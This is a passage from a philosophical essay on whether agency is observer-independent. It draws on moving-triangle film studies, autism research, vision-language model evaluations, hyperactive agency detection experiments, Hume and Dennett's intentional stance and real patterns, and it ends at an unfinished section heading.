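An inborn mechanism can also change with experience. *Neural correlates of innate preference for upward motion* (2026) starts from the view that evolution has wired the detection of some signs of life into the brain. It describes an experiment in which inexperienced chicks couldn't tell which way a point-light hen was walking when the display was upside down. People also do worse with upside-down displays, but in astronauts this difference shrinks after time in microgravity.

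Infants appear to have more than one way of identifying an agent. A twelve-month-old will look where a faceless furry object turns if it has earlier beeped or lit up in response to her. Beier and Carey (2013) studied infants who only watched an object interact with someone else, and concluded that they rely on a separate mechanism that is more sensitive to context. Seeing an object start to move without being touched also helps in some cases, but *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* cites several studies in which infants attributed goals to objects that hadn't moved on their own, or failed to attribute them to objects that had. Either agency has no single mechanism, or several mechanisms contribute to one category.

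### What autistic viewers report

Research on autism suggests that recognising agents and understanding their minds are partly separate abilities. In 2000, Abell, Happé and Frith published short films in which two triangles drift independently, interact simply, such as by following, or try to affect each other's thoughts, such as by coaxing or mocking. Autistic children described mental states less often than typically developing eight-year-olds, though about as often as children with general intellectual impairments. The mental states they mentioned often didn't fit the film.

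In the same year, Klin asked autistic adolescents and adults of normal verbal intelligence to describe the 1944 film. They identified about a quarter of the social elements in the story, and about a third of what they attributed to the shapes had nothing to do with the plot. So they did see agency in the shapes, but much of what they described differed from what other viewers said.

*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with average human scores from a 2002 study in which Castelli and colleagues showed the triangle films to autistic and non-autistic adults. For the coaxing and mocking films, the non-autistic adults' descriptions averaged 4.3 out of 5 for how much intention they attributed and 1.7 out of 3 for how well they fitted the films. The autistic adults' descriptions averaged 2.9 and 0.5. The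 two groups hardly differed on films in which one triangle followed or chased the other.

The evidence that autism impairs the recognition of thoughts but not of goals is uncertain. Coaxing is harder to recognise than chasing, so almost any difficulty with the task might show up first with coaxing. The evidence also relies on people's descriptions of the films, which take skill with words. White and colleagues avoided this problem in 2011 by giving 16 autistic and 15 non-autistic adults multiple-choice questions. The autistic group was still less accurate, including when sorting films by whether they showed a mental interaction, a physical one or neither, so the difficulty may not be limited to recognising thoughts.

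The difficulty may be mutual. In 2016, Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic adults to make such films by moving two triangles. Non-autistic viewers were worse at interpreting the films made by autistic people than those made by non-autistic people. Some of what looks like a general ability to infer mental states from motion may therefore be an ability to understand people who move things the way we do.

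Gao and Tang's "ladder of agency" is one way to connect these abilities. They claim that perception supplies the category of agent, so someone who wonders what a moving shape wants doesn't first have to reason their way to the idea of an agent. The results with half-speed films and the autistic adults' success with chasing both fit this claim. However, perception could supply a category that experience has shaped, as it does with written words. The ladder can at most explain why agency feels basic to an adult. It doesn't show that infants are born with the category or that the category is accurate.

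### Whether agency has a definition

A definition of agency describes the capacity itself. A child can have the category of agent without knowing that definition, just as she can feel heat without a theory of it. The important question for psychology is whether the infant's category is made of simpler categories.

One of the more promising proposals is that infants' concept of agency has the structure revealed by the pointless jump. To find the jump odd, an infant has to connect a movement, an outcome and an obstacle, none of which is itself an agent, and expect the movement to be an efficient way of reaching the outcome given the obstacle. Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, credits young infants with "a sophisticated teleological representation", meaning that they understand an action in terms of the end it serves. The concept doesn't seem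 to be a checklist of movements, because self-started motion is neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to attribute a goal.

But an outcome isn't necessarily a goal. A ball that rolls down a hill by the shortest path reaches the bottom efficiently, but the bottom isn't its goal. If we define a goal as an outcome that an agent acts to bring about, we can't then define an agent as a thing with goals without going in a circle. We would expect this circularity if the concept of agency were primitive, but also if nobody had yet found the right definition, so this is the least secure of the claims that agency is a primitive.

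### Machines that watch the triangles

For *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) built 500 animations in the style of the 1944 film. Unlike the film's cardboard triangles, the shapes move under a program that gives each one a goal, such as carrying a disc to a corner or stopping another shape from doing so, and plans its movements to achieve it. There is therefore a right answer about which goal the program gave each shape.

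Two hundred people judged 100 of these animations, with 20 people watching each. When Ying and colleagues repeatedly split the viewers into two halves, the halves' average answers correlated at 0.92 for goals and 0.96 for whether the shapes were friendly, hostile or neutral. The viewers' accuracy was 78 per cent for goals and 89 per cent for relationships. But the list of goals they chose from had no option for a shape without one. The results therefore show that people can tell which goal a shape has when told that it has one, but not whether they can recognise that it has one at all.

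Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model (an AI system that takes in images and answers in words), matched the human answers much less well, particularly when two shapes competed for the same disc. A program called SIMPLE came closer, with answers that correlated with human ones at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. It simulates how the shapes would move under different combinations of goals, relationships and physical strengths, and favours the combinations whose simulated paths best match the film. But SIMPLE's results aren't independent evidence that agents exist, because its designers built goal-seeking agents into every explanation it can test.

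Zhang and colleagues tested nine vision-language models on twelve of the triangle films, each shown as a numbered grid of 16 still frames. For the coaxing and mocking films, the models' descriptions averaged 2.3 out of 5 for intention and 0.9 out of 3 for fit, well below the non-autistic adults. The models came closer to human averages on films with simple goals or random movement. In a smaller test of four models, reversing the order of the frames barely changed the average score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models match patterns of motion without following the order of events, but Heider and Simmel's viewers also saw human actions in the reversed film, so this is only one possible explanation. A grid of stills is also a poor substitute for a film, and other AI models scored the descriptions, whereas human raters scored those of Castelli's viewers.

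Models do better with pictures of people. *Vision Language Models See What You Want But Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports high performance on questions about intentions, many of them set in real-world scenes. According to AlphaGalileo's *AI can evaluate social situations similar to humans*, researchers in Turku found that AI can judge social features in images and videos of people almost as reliably as humans. But *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (2025) reports that models often fail to recognise an action when only points of light show the body's movement.

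Real scenes contain faces and postures that dots lack, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that vision-language models learn from captions, and people have written far more captions for photographs than for moving triangles. In these captions, someone has already decided that the man is running *for* the bus or that the dog is *chasing* the cat. The training data probably also includes descriptions of the 1944 film that call the triangle a bully. When a model calls a triangle a bully, it may be repeating our judgment, so its agreement with us would be weak evidence that the judgment is correct.

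### What agreement among observers is worth

If infants, adults in different cultures, animals and machines all pick out the same things as agents, the simplest explanation may be that those things really are agents. The strength of this convergence argument depends on how independent the observers are. Suppose an observer says "agent" 80 per cent of the time when something has a goal and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't. One report of "agent" multiplies the odds that the thing has a goal by four. Two reports multiply them by sixteen if the observers' mistakes are unrelated, but only by four if the second observer copied the first.

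Human observers are far from independent. The Germans and the Shuar grew up in different cultures but inherited much the same visual system. The chicks may not be independent observers either. Birds and mammals separated over 300 million years ago (De Roni, Geraci and colleagues, 2023, *Sensitivity to the role of an animated agent from observed interactions*), but Lemaire and Vallortigara think that both probably inherited their attraction to signs of life from a common ancestor. If that ancestor's visual system made a mistake, all its descendants could have inherited it.

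People can agree and still be wrong. Viewers of the 1944 film who agreed that the large triangle was a bully had detected a real purpose, Heider's, but attributed it to the cardboard shape. Ying and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they compared some of their program's animations with versions in which people steered the shapes. Viewers identified the goals in both and rated the behaviour almost equally human-like, at 3.98 out of 5 for the program's shapes and 4.06 for those that people controlled. They could tell what the movement was meant to achieve, but not whether a person or a program was directing it.

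Inherited agreement is still some evidence, since animals that consistently confused predators with falling leaves would have left few descendants. Spiders may provide more independent evidence, because their eyes and brains evolved largely separately from ours. Lemaire and Vallortigara list them among the animals that seem able to tell biological from non-biological motion. If spiders and vertebrates arrived at this distinction separately, animals probably move in a distinctive way regardless of who is watching. But a spider could tell a walking animal from scattered dots without having a category for things with goals.

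A machine that learned only to predict the next frame of unlabelled films could be more independent than the current models. If it came to represent the wolf that pursues the cursor differently from the chevrons that only point at it, without being trained on the word "chase", it couldn't have taken that distinction from human descriptions. People would still have chosen its films, and they would have to decide which of its internal states to count as a category of agents.

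## The argument that agency is projected

Observers might agree about which things are agents because they all project agency in the same way. This idea is old, and its best-known modern version is that we evolved to see more agents than there are.

### Hume on what the mind adds

The philosopher David Hume first applied the idea of projection to causes. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he asks where we get the idea that a cause makes its effect happen. When one billiard ball hits another, we see the first ball arrive and the second leave, but we don't see the first make the second move. After watching many collisions, we expect the second ball to move as soon as the first approaches. Hume argues that the repetition can't have shown us anything new in the balls, since each collision looks like the last, or changed the balls, since a collision a year ago has no influence on one today.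 It has changed only us, because we now feel our thoughts pass from one ball to the other, and we mistake this feeling for a power in the first ball. The mind, Hume writes, has "a great propensity to spread itself on external objects". He compares the mistake to imagining that a smell occupies the same place as the object we see when we smell it.

At one point Hume calls the power he is looking for "agency", but he means the power to produce an effect of any kind, which a billiard ball would have as much as a person. His argument therefore doesn't support the view that collisions are real and only purposes are projected. Hume also denies that we get the idea of power by feeling it in our own will and transferring it to matter. He says we learn what our will can do only from experience, just as we learn what one ball does to another.

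Hume turned to thought and purpose in his *Natural History of Religion* (1757), where he claimed that people tend to "conceive all beings like themselves" (quoted in De Cruz, 2015, *The Relevance of Hume's Natural History of Religion for Cognitive Science*). They see faces in the moon and armies in the clouds, and they ascribe malice or goodwill to whatever hurts or pleases them. This is much closer to the projection of agency, but it is more modest, because it explains why we see too many agents without suggesting that there are none. Hume says that people transfer to other things the qualities they know from themselves, which implies that people have those qualities. He adds that experience and reflection can correct the tendency.

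### Guthrie, Barrett and the detection device

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie gave an evolutionary explanation for the tendency Hume described. As De Cruz summarises his 1993 account, overlooking a tiger behind a bush is far more dangerous than seeing a face in a cloud, so natural selection has left us prone to seeing agents that aren't there. Other people matter to us more than almost anything else, so most of the agents we imagine resemble people. Guthrie thought that belief in gods and spirits grew out of such mistakes.

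In 2000, the psychologist Justin Barrett extended the idea from human beings to agents of every kind. He proposed that people have a hyperactive agency detection device, a mental mechanism that responds to slight or ambiguous signs of an agent. On his account, the sound of a branch breaking in a dark forest can set it off, and we then use our ability to reason about minds to attribute beliefs and desires to the agent. In 2007, Lisdorf suggested that we are instead too quick to see an intention behind an event, a proposal closer to Dennett's intentional stance.

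Barrett's theory claims that people detect agents quickly and from very little information, and that the mechanism they use is biased toward detecting agents that aren't there. Experiments on chasing and on single moving dots support the first claim. The second matters more to the argument for projection but has much weaker support.

### Whether people see too many agents

Barrett predicted that people would make more false detections when they felt threatened. *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) tested this in six experiments with 233 participants, mostly students in Amsterdam. In four of the experiments, participants watched moving dots and said whether they saw a human figure. Twelve of the dots marked the joints of a walking person on half the trials, and made the same movements from scrambled positions on the other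 half. Between 48 and 192 additional dots made the walker harder to find. To create a sense of threat, the experimenters showed pictures of things like snakes and guns or played horror music.

Threat did not make participants more likely to report a walker who wasn't there. They also tended to miss walkers who were present more often than they reported walkers who were absent, which is the opposite of what Barrett's theory suggests. Maij and colleagues found the same pattern when the threat was a dark basement in virtual reality and participants listened for voices in noise.

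The remaining experiment used moving shapes. Participants saw intention in 96.2 per cent of clips designed to show it, such as one shape chasing another, and in only 10.3 per cent of clips in which shapes bounced off walls and each other. But they also saw it in 55.1 per cent of clips in which the shapes moved at random. This is the six experiments' best evidence for a bias, though the random clips may have contained signs of agency. The shapes in them never touched, and Maij and colleagues had sped up all the clips. Shapes look alive when they turn to avoid a collision or move fast. Horror music made participants worse at telling the clips apart but no more inclined to see intention.

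These experiments aren't decisive, because the threats were mild. In one, participants found the snakes and guns no more frightening than dirty toilets and cockroaches. In the experiment with moving shapes, horror music raised average anxiety only from 1.13 to 1.49 on a five-point scale. Participants also had nothing to fear from missing a walker. Some other studies do find more false detections. Maij and colleagues cite one in which people were more likely to mistake a rope for a snake while listening to fearful music. De Cruz describes another in which religious believers were better than non-believers at finding faces in landscapes, but also reported more faces where the experimenters hadn't put any.

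Szymanek (2024) calls the experimental evidence for the device inconclusive and mentions an alternative that Andersen proposed in 2019. Andersen's theory draws on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly guesses what is out there and uses the senses to correct its guesses. The senses correct very little in fog or darkness, so someone who expects to meet a ghost is more likely to feel that one is present. According to *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, the two theories make different predictions about how feeling threatened affects detection. If Andersen is right, false detections depend largely on what people expect, and there may be no built-in bias toward agents.

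### The argument in four steps

Nobody needs a special device to argue that agency is projected. The argument goes as follows:

1. We attribute agency where there is none.
2. The same mechanism produces all our attributions of agency.
3. What explains the mechanism's output is its usefulness to us, not the presence of agents.
4. So we have no reason to think that agency is observer-independent.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument because it tries to undermine a belief by explaining where the belief came from. Suppose a woman discovers that she suspects her neighbour of theft only because she once dreamed about it. She should drop the suspicion unless she has other evidence, but she shouldn't conclude that he is innocent, since the dream is no evidence of that either. In the same way, even a successful debunking argument would remove our reason to believe in agents without giving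 us a reason to believe that there aren't any.

### The film as a depiction

De Cruz argues that viewers of animations like the moving-triangles film accurately judge what the animators wanted to convey. This makes them sensitive to agency but not necessarily oversensitive, even though they seem to attribute it where there is none. Recognising a face in a portrait doesn't show that faces are projected, though there is only paint on the canvas. Viewers of the film may likewise be indirectly tracking a real intention, since Heider meant the large triangle to be a bully.

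The study that compared Germans with the Shuar, *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone* (Barrett, Todd and colleagues, 2005), supports this reply. Its first author is the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett, not the Barrett who proposed the detection device. The experimenters assigned each pair of people steering the figures one of six kinds of interaction: chasing, fighting, courting, following, guarding or playing. A third person watched and guessed which it was, and all three earned a Deutschmark if the guess was right. The experimenters then showed the four clearest recordings of each kind to twelve other German adults. These viewers chose correctly 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing. They did best on chasing (88 per cent) and worst on guarding (63 per cent), which they most often mistook for playing.

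So movement alone can reveal what the person behind it intends. The 75 per cent figure probably overstates its accuracy in ordinary life, because the players had a financial reason to exaggerate and the experimenters discarded the less clear recordings. In an earlier version of the study, without payment and with explicit instructions about how to move, accuracy was only 49 per cent. The viewers also had to choose one of the six intentions, so the study doesn't show how often people see intention where there isn't any.

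The depiction reply doesn't cover every case, since the moon isn't a portrait and thunder doesn't express anyone's anger. So the first premise is true, but the film is poor evidence for the kind of projection the argument needs, in which an observer finds agency that nobody put there.

Experiments with simple shapes may also make people look more mistaken than they are. In *Beyond the Courtroom*, Machery, Kneer and colleagues showed 782 people an animation of a marble that either helped a mouse through a door or blocked its way. Some saw the marble roll along a path determined by its entry and the shape of the room. Others saw it move by itself and respond to the mouse. The second group gave much higher ratings for beliefs, desires and free will, but the questions asked whether the marble *seemed* to have them. A person can say yes while knowing that it is a marble, just as she can say that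 the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion seem unequal while knowing they are equal.

### What counts as a mistake

Calling an attribution of agency a mistake implies that it could have been correct. The reference entry *Hypersensitive Agency Detection* defines its subject as the tendency to attribute agency where it doesn't exist or is unlikely to exist. This definition makes sense only if there is a difference between things that have agency and things that don't. We say that the large triangle isn't an agent because it wouldn't look for another way out if someone had glued the door shut. A cat shut in a kitchen might well look for one. Someone who says that the cat isn't an agent either needs another explanation of what the triangle lacks.

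Someone who thinks agency is projected can answer that a judgment can be mistaken even if no judgment of that kind is ever correct. Everyone who identified a person as a witch was wrong, because nobody has magical powers, and we can know this without having met a real witch. The claim that every attribution of agency is mistaken is therefore coherent, and the meaning of "mistake" can't refute it.

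But a sceptic who compares agency to witchcraft has to say what agency would be if it existed. We can call all accusations of witchcraft false because we know that a witch would need magical powers. If an agent is a system that steers toward a goal by its own activity, the cat seems to qualify, and the sceptic has to show that the cat's goals are not really its own. If she means something more demanding, such as a power to act independently of physical causes, she may be right that nothing has it, but the cat could still be an agent in the sense that this inquiry began with.

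### One mechanism for every attribution

The argument moves from our mistakes about the triangles in the film to our judgments about people by assuming that a single mechanism produces all our attributions of agency. Without that premise, the film would not be evidence about human agency. Machery and colleagues provide some support for the premise, since the same kinds of movement led people to ascribe beliefs, desires and free will together. However, they varied only how the marble moved and whether it helped or hindered the mouse, so their experiment can't show that we have no other way of recognising an agent.

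There is good reason to think we have other ways of detecting agency. Infants seem to use separate mechanisms for things that respond to them and things that interact with someone else. Adults can also overrule what they see, as viewers of the film do when they conclude that cardboard has no desires. We might learn whether a cell is pursuing a bacterium by moving the bacterium and checking whether the cell changes direction. A computer could record both positions and calculate how closely one depends on the other before anyone watched footage of the cell. This would answer a defender of the premise who said that someone still has to see the change of direction as pursuit. The calculation wouldn't prove that the cell has a goal, but it would show, without relying on any impression of agency, that the cell's path depends on where the bacterium is.

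Even if there were only one mechanism, its mistakes wouldn't make it worthless. In the experiment with moving shapes, participants were about nine times as likely to see intention in a clip designed to show it as in one showing mechanical collisions. A report of intention would therefore multiply the odds that the clip was intentional rather than mechanical by about nine, but by less than two if the alternative was random movement. The same observers can thus be very informative about one distinction and almost useless about another. Debunking all attributions of agency would require evidence that people generally fail to distinguish agents from other things, not just a list of errors.

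### False alarms and real predators

Guthrie's point about the harm from each kind of mistake best supports the premise that usefulness, rather than the presence of agents, explains what the mechanism produces. Suppose an animal hears a rustle. It loses 99 units of whatever matters to its survival if it ignores a predator, and 1 unit if it runs from the wind. Let *p* be the probability that a predator made the noise. The animal loses 99*p* units on average by ignoring the rustle and 1 − *p* by running. It therefore loses less by running whenever 99*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 0.01.

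Suppose that predators cause 2 per cent of rustles and that the animal can't tell which. Since 0.02 is greater than 0.01, it should run every time, and 98 per cent of its alarms will be false. The predators behind the other 2 per cent are real, though someone who studied only the animal's behaviour might think it was imagining them.

The animal can do much better if it learns whether the rustle is approaching. Suppose 90 per cent of predators come steadily closer, but only 10 per cent of harmless rustles seem to. A rustle that doesn't approach then has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of being a predator, so the animal can safely ignore it.

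| Policy, over 1,000 rustles | Predators missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every rustle | 20 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Run from every rustle | 0 | 980 | 980 |
| Run only if the rustle approaches | 2 | 98 | 296 |

The third policy leads to the smallest losses because it tracks predators better, even though 98 of its 116 alarms are still false. Natural selection can therefore favour accuracy and still leave a very high rate of false alarms.

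The example also shows why usefulness and the presence of agents aren't rival explanations. Without predators, an animal would lose nothing by ignoring every rustle and 1,000 by running from every one. The alarm is useful because some rustles come from predators. The woman's dream about her neighbour is very different, because it would have been just as likely if he were honest.

A debunker can fairly reply that the calculation requires dangerous things but not agents, since nothing in the table depends on what a leopard wants. But a falling rock is also dangerous, and it calls for a different response, because an animal can avoid a rock by stepping aside, while a leopard will turn and follow. A category that includes leopards and excludes rocks is useful partly because leopards adjust to what their prey does. The debunker must either accept that this adjustment is a real part of agency or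 explain why it has nothing to do with having a goal.

An animal can run from a possible predator without believing that one is there. When *p* is 0.02, a sensible animal runs even though the noise was probably the wind. Evolution could therefore have made us cautious without making us quick to believe that an agent is present. This might be why the students in Amsterdam, who had no reason to run from anything, leaned toward saying that nobody was there.

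### Whether projecting takes an agent

A critic might say that the claim that all agency is projected undermines itself. Projecting seems to be an act, and acts need agents. If a woman is an agent only because an observer projects agency onto her, the observer must be an agent too. His agency must then come from a second observer, whose agency must come from a third, and so on without end. So at least one observer must be an agent in their own right.

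Hume considered a similar complaint about causes, that it is absurd to take power away from everything that acts and give it to a mind that only perceives. He accepted that events follow a regular order that doesn't depend on our thoughts, as when one ball's arrival is always followed by another's departure. He denied only that we observe any further connection. He then applied the same account to the mind. Seeing one ball approach is regularly followed by the idea of the other moving, and we don't observe any special power there either. On Hume's view, then, projection happens in a mind but isn't an exercise of power by it.

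The defender of projected agency can use this answer too. For someone to see the triangle as wanting to escape, her brain only has to represent it that way, without any decision on her part. A security camera can label a coat on a hook as a person, and few people would call the camera an agent for doing so. If projection requires only representation, the observer need not be an agent, and there is no regress.

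How well this works depends on what representation requires. A state can misrepresent something only if there is a way the state is supposed to be. On the theories Westfall appeals to, the state's purpose determines what that way is. If purposes are also projections, the projection of agency depends on another projection, and the regress begins again. The defender can avoid the regress by accepting that some biological functions don't depend on observers, or by adopting a theory of representation that doesn't mention purposes. Accepting real functions doesn't commit her to real agents, since a heart has the function of pumping blood but isn't an agent. But she can then no longer object to goals just on the ground that nature contains no purposes.

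### Agency as something like colour

All of this treats projection as a mistake. A milder view is that agency depends on observers in the way colour might, without being an illusion. According to one theory of colour, to be red is to be disposed to look red to normal people in normal light. On this theory, we are usually right when we call tomatoes red, and a tomato in a closed refrigerator is still red because it would look red if someone opened the door. Agency could similarly be a disposition to look like an agent to observers like us. We would then be right to call a cat an agent, though a full account of its agency would have to mention us.

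The triangles are a problem for the comparison between agency and color. They look like agents to almost everybody, in good light and after repeated viewing, yet they aren't agents. If something looks red to everybody in those circumstances, it is hard to see what more it would need to be red. A crocodile lying still in a river poses the opposite problem. It is an agent, since it is waiting for prey to come closer, but it may look like a log to everyone who passes.

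One possible solution is to define an agent as whatever would look like one to somebody who had watched it long enough and tested how it responds to obstacles. This definition would include the crocodile and exclude the triangles. But the test seems to work because it reveals how the crocodile responds to obstacles, and the crocodile would respond that way even if nobody were watching or people had never evolved a tendency to see agents.

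Disagreement between cultures raises another difficulty. Ngöbe adults attribute more agency to plants than US students do. If agency is a disposition to affect observers, a tree might be an agent for the Ngöbe but not for the students, and neither group would be wrong. Some people may welcome this result, but it means that an apparent disagreement about trees is a difference between the people looking at them.

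Desmond and Huneman's *The Ontology of Organismic Agency* defends another middle position, based on Kant. Biologists say that bacteria swim toward sugar to get food, as if the bacteria had a goal. One way to avoid taking this literally is to treat it as shorthand for natural selection: bacteria that swam toward sugar left more descendants. Desmond and Huneman argue that attempts to replace talk of goals in this way haven't yet succeeded. But they deny that agency belongs to organisms the way mass does. In their view, we attribute agency to organisms because we are rational agents ourselves, and no being with our kind of reason could avoid doing so.

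Desmond and Huneman reject the idea that evolved errors explain our attributions of agency, so their view doesn't depend on false alarms as the debunking argument does. It also differs from the comparison with colour. A creature with different eyes might see different colours, but on their view any rational agent would have to see organisms as having goals. However, their explanation begins with our own rational agency, so it can't show that observers add all agency to the world. And we may be unable to avoid explaining bacteria in terms of goals because bacteria really do steer toward food, in which case the explanation could be literally true.

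## Agency as a pattern that supports prediction

If we assume that a bacterium swims toward sugar to get food, we can predict where it will go if the sugar moves. On Daniel Dennett's account of agency, we are right to attribute goals and beliefs to a system if doing so helps us predict its behavior in this way, and we don't get to decide whether it helps.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

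*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies for predicting the behavior of a chess-playing computer. Suppose the computer's opponent has left a knight undefended as bait, and the computer will lose its queen five moves later if it takes the knight.

A spectator who takes the intentional stance assumes that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position. She looks for the best move, notices the trap, and predicts that the computer will leave the knight alone. She can do this without understanding computers, as long as she understands chess.

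A programmer who takes the design stance assumes that the computer will do what its designers built it to do. He reads the code and finds that it searches only three moves ahead, and that at this depth taking the knight still looks like a gain. He predicts that the computer will take the knight, and he will be right unless something breaks.

An engineer who takes the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from its actual state and the laws of nature. If she finds that a chip is overheating, she predicts that the computer will shut down before it makes a move. To predict an ordinary move this way, she would have to follow the voltages in millions of transistors, so people mostly take the physical stance when something isn't working as it should. *Intentional systems* (Coyne, 2023) gives the example of wet matches that don't light.

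When the three predictions conflict, the physical one is the most reliable and the intentional one the least, but the intentional one takes the least work. Dennett (1991) says in *Real Patterns* that the intentional prediction can usually rule out only 90 per cent of the legal moves in chess. In a position with 30 legal moves, the spectator would still have three candidates left, but she would have ruled out the other 27 in a few seconds.

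If a thing counted as an agent whenever we could predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it, almost everything would be an agent. In his 1981 essay *True Believers*, Dennett imagines someone who says that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move. But we could already predict that without mentioning beliefs, so the attribution gains us nothing.

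### What perfect physics would miss

One objection is that we attribute beliefs to people only because we don't know enough physics, and that someone who did would find this as useless for prediction as attributing beliefs to a lectern. *True Believers* answers with a story about Martians who can predict the movement of every particle on Earth.

A stockbroker decides to buy 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he places the order. But he could have used the other hand or worded the order differently, and the market would have responded the same way. Martians who tracked only the particles' actual movements wouldn't see what these alternatives have in common. Dennett concludes that they would be missing something perfectly objective.

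Dennett then imagines an Earthling and a Martian competing to predict what will happen. The Earthling hears a woman on the telephone ask her husband to pick up wine on his way home with his boss, and predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can make the same prediction only through an enormous calculation, and the Earthling's success looks to him like a miracle. If one road is closed, the husband will probably take another and still arrive with the wine. In a passage reproduced on Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that such patterns "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great vigor".

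The Martians could find the pattern too, by calculating what would happen if each road were closed and noticing that the wine usually arrives. So the pattern isn't a product of our ignorance, since even someone who knew the state of every particle would still have to discover it. It is also the kind of pattern we expect from an agent, because the husband reaches the same outcome by different routes. A ball released anywhere in a bowl also ends up at the bottom, but we can predict that just as easily without assuming the ball has a goal.

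### Bar codes and compression

*Real Patterns* gives a more exact account of what a pattern is. Dennett printed six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. His program alternated ten black dots with ten white dots along each row, starting with black, which produced five black squares. It also added random noise in varying amounts, so one picture shows almost perfect squares and another looks like pure static.

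Suppose you want to send one of these pictures to somebody who can't see it. You could list the colour of every dot, using one bit for each of the 900 dots. Or you could send the rule, ten black then ten white, followed by a list of the dots that break it. If the second message is shorter, the picture contains a pattern. Dennett adapted this test from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series itself.

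How much the rule saves depends on how many dots break it. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes about 10 bits, so if nine dots are wrong, listing them takes only about 90 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, 225 in all, the list takes 2,250 bits, which is more than describing the picture without the rule. A better code that uses the fact that most dots follow the rule needs only about 730 bits, so the squares are still a pattern in that picture, though a weaker one. If half the dots are wrong, the rule saves nothing.

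A code has to work for any picture of 900 dots, and there are so many possible pictures that their names would have to be about 900 bits long. Naming one picture "A" and sending that letter is therefore not a fair way to shorten the message.

On this definition, a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, even if nobody ever thinks of it. People notice the squares because human vision is good at detecting edges. Hardly anyone would notice a pattern in the same dots written as a string of letters and digits, and a creature with different senses might notice a pattern that we miss.

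Two observers can also find different patterns in the same dots. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the colour of the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts frequent losses from noise. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones calls noise, so he loses less often but takes longer over each bet. If each bet wins or loses a dollar, Jones gains an average of 50 cents per bet by being right 75 per cent of the time, while Brown gains 90 cents by being right 95 per cent of the time. But if Jones can place two bets in the time Brown takes to place one, Jones earns more. Both patterns are real, because each lets its user keep winning. Which is better to use depends on how fast the gambler can calculate and how much a mistake costs him.

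### Gliders and a chess player made of dots

John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the square stays as it is. If three are on, it is on at the next step, and otherwise it is off. Anyone who applies this rule can predict everything that will happen on the grid, as the Martians can on Earth.

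Some groups of squares behave like objects. A glider has five squares that are on, and after four steps it regains its original shape one square further along a diagonal. To predict where a glider will be after 400 steps, one can apply the rule 400 times to every square in the area, or work out that it will have moved 100 squares diagonally if nothing gets in the way. The glider is a real pattern because it makes this shortcut possible, even though gliders aren't part of the rule and the squares themselves never move.

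A glider isn't an agent, since it doesn't steer around obstacles. Compression can therefore show that a pattern is real without showing that it is a pattern of agency. To show agency, Dennett needs a pattern that we can describe efficiently only by mentioning goals or beliefs.

His example is a chess computer built out of gliders and similar groups. Mathematicians have proved that the Game of Life can contain a computer able to run any program. Dennett quotes William Poundstone's estimate that a self-copying machine containing such a computer would take up about ten trillion squares. If each square were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and the machine would look like a hazy glow to anyone far enough away to see all of it. Someone who guessed that such a glow was playing chess, and learned which groups of squares stood for which moves, could predict what it would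 do by looking for a good move, instead of calculating trillions of squares through hundreds of thousands of steps.

### Mild realism

Dennett calls his position mild realism. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful in physics though nobody can find one by taking an object apart. A ring's centre of gravity lies in the empty space in the middle, but an engineer who ignores it will make mistakes. Similarly, a person's beliefs could be real features of how she is disposed to behave without being separate items in her brain.

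The philosopher Richard Rorty held that such patterns exist only in the observer's mind. Dennett asks how Rorty could then distinguish everyday psychology from astrology, which also finds elaborate patterns in events. Although people have made money selling astrological predictions, no one has made money by betting on them.

This answer also accounts for the crocodile that looks like a log, which was a problem for the comparison with colour. Anyone who predicts that it will lunge at prey will do better than someone who predicts that it will float past. The pattern exists whether or not anyone uses it. Whether an observer uses that pattern or another depends on what she wants to know and how much she can calculate.

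Dennett accepts that this choice can lead to serious disagreement. Suppose Jones and Brown give different accounts of what a woman named Ella believes and wants. Both predict her behavior well over the years, but they occasionally disagree, perhaps even about whether she will take her own life. One will be right about that, but the other may be right next time. If neither can improve his account by studying such cases, Dennett thinks there need be no deeper fact that makes either account the true one. His view allows more disagreement than Donald Davidson's comparison of rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which never disagree about how hot it is. For Dennett, it can be a fact independent of any observer that treating Ella as an agent works, even if there is no such fact about exactly what she wants.

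### Betting on the triangles

The moving-triangles film seems to be a problem for this view. Calling the large triangle a bully describes the action much more briefly than listing the shapes' positions in every frame. It also helps a viewer who has seen the triangle win the fight correctly predict that it will go after the other two when it gets out of the house.

The film contains a real pattern, but only for as long as the story lasts. The viewer can't win a bet about what the triangle would do if someone glued the door shut, because the film runs the same way every time. Dennett describes each of his pictures as "a window on an indefinitely larger world of further data". For a cat, that larger world includes what it does when someone shuts a door or moves its food, and the intentional stance still works in those cases. The viewer's predictions about the film track the plans of Heider rather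 than those of the triangle.

Betting also distinguishes real pursuit from apparent pursuit in the chasing experiments. A bet that the wolf is pursuing its target succeeds more often than chance, even when the wolf's course is too indirect for people to notice the chase. The same bet on the chevrons does no better than chance, although they appear to be chasing.

### Whether beliefs must be inner causes

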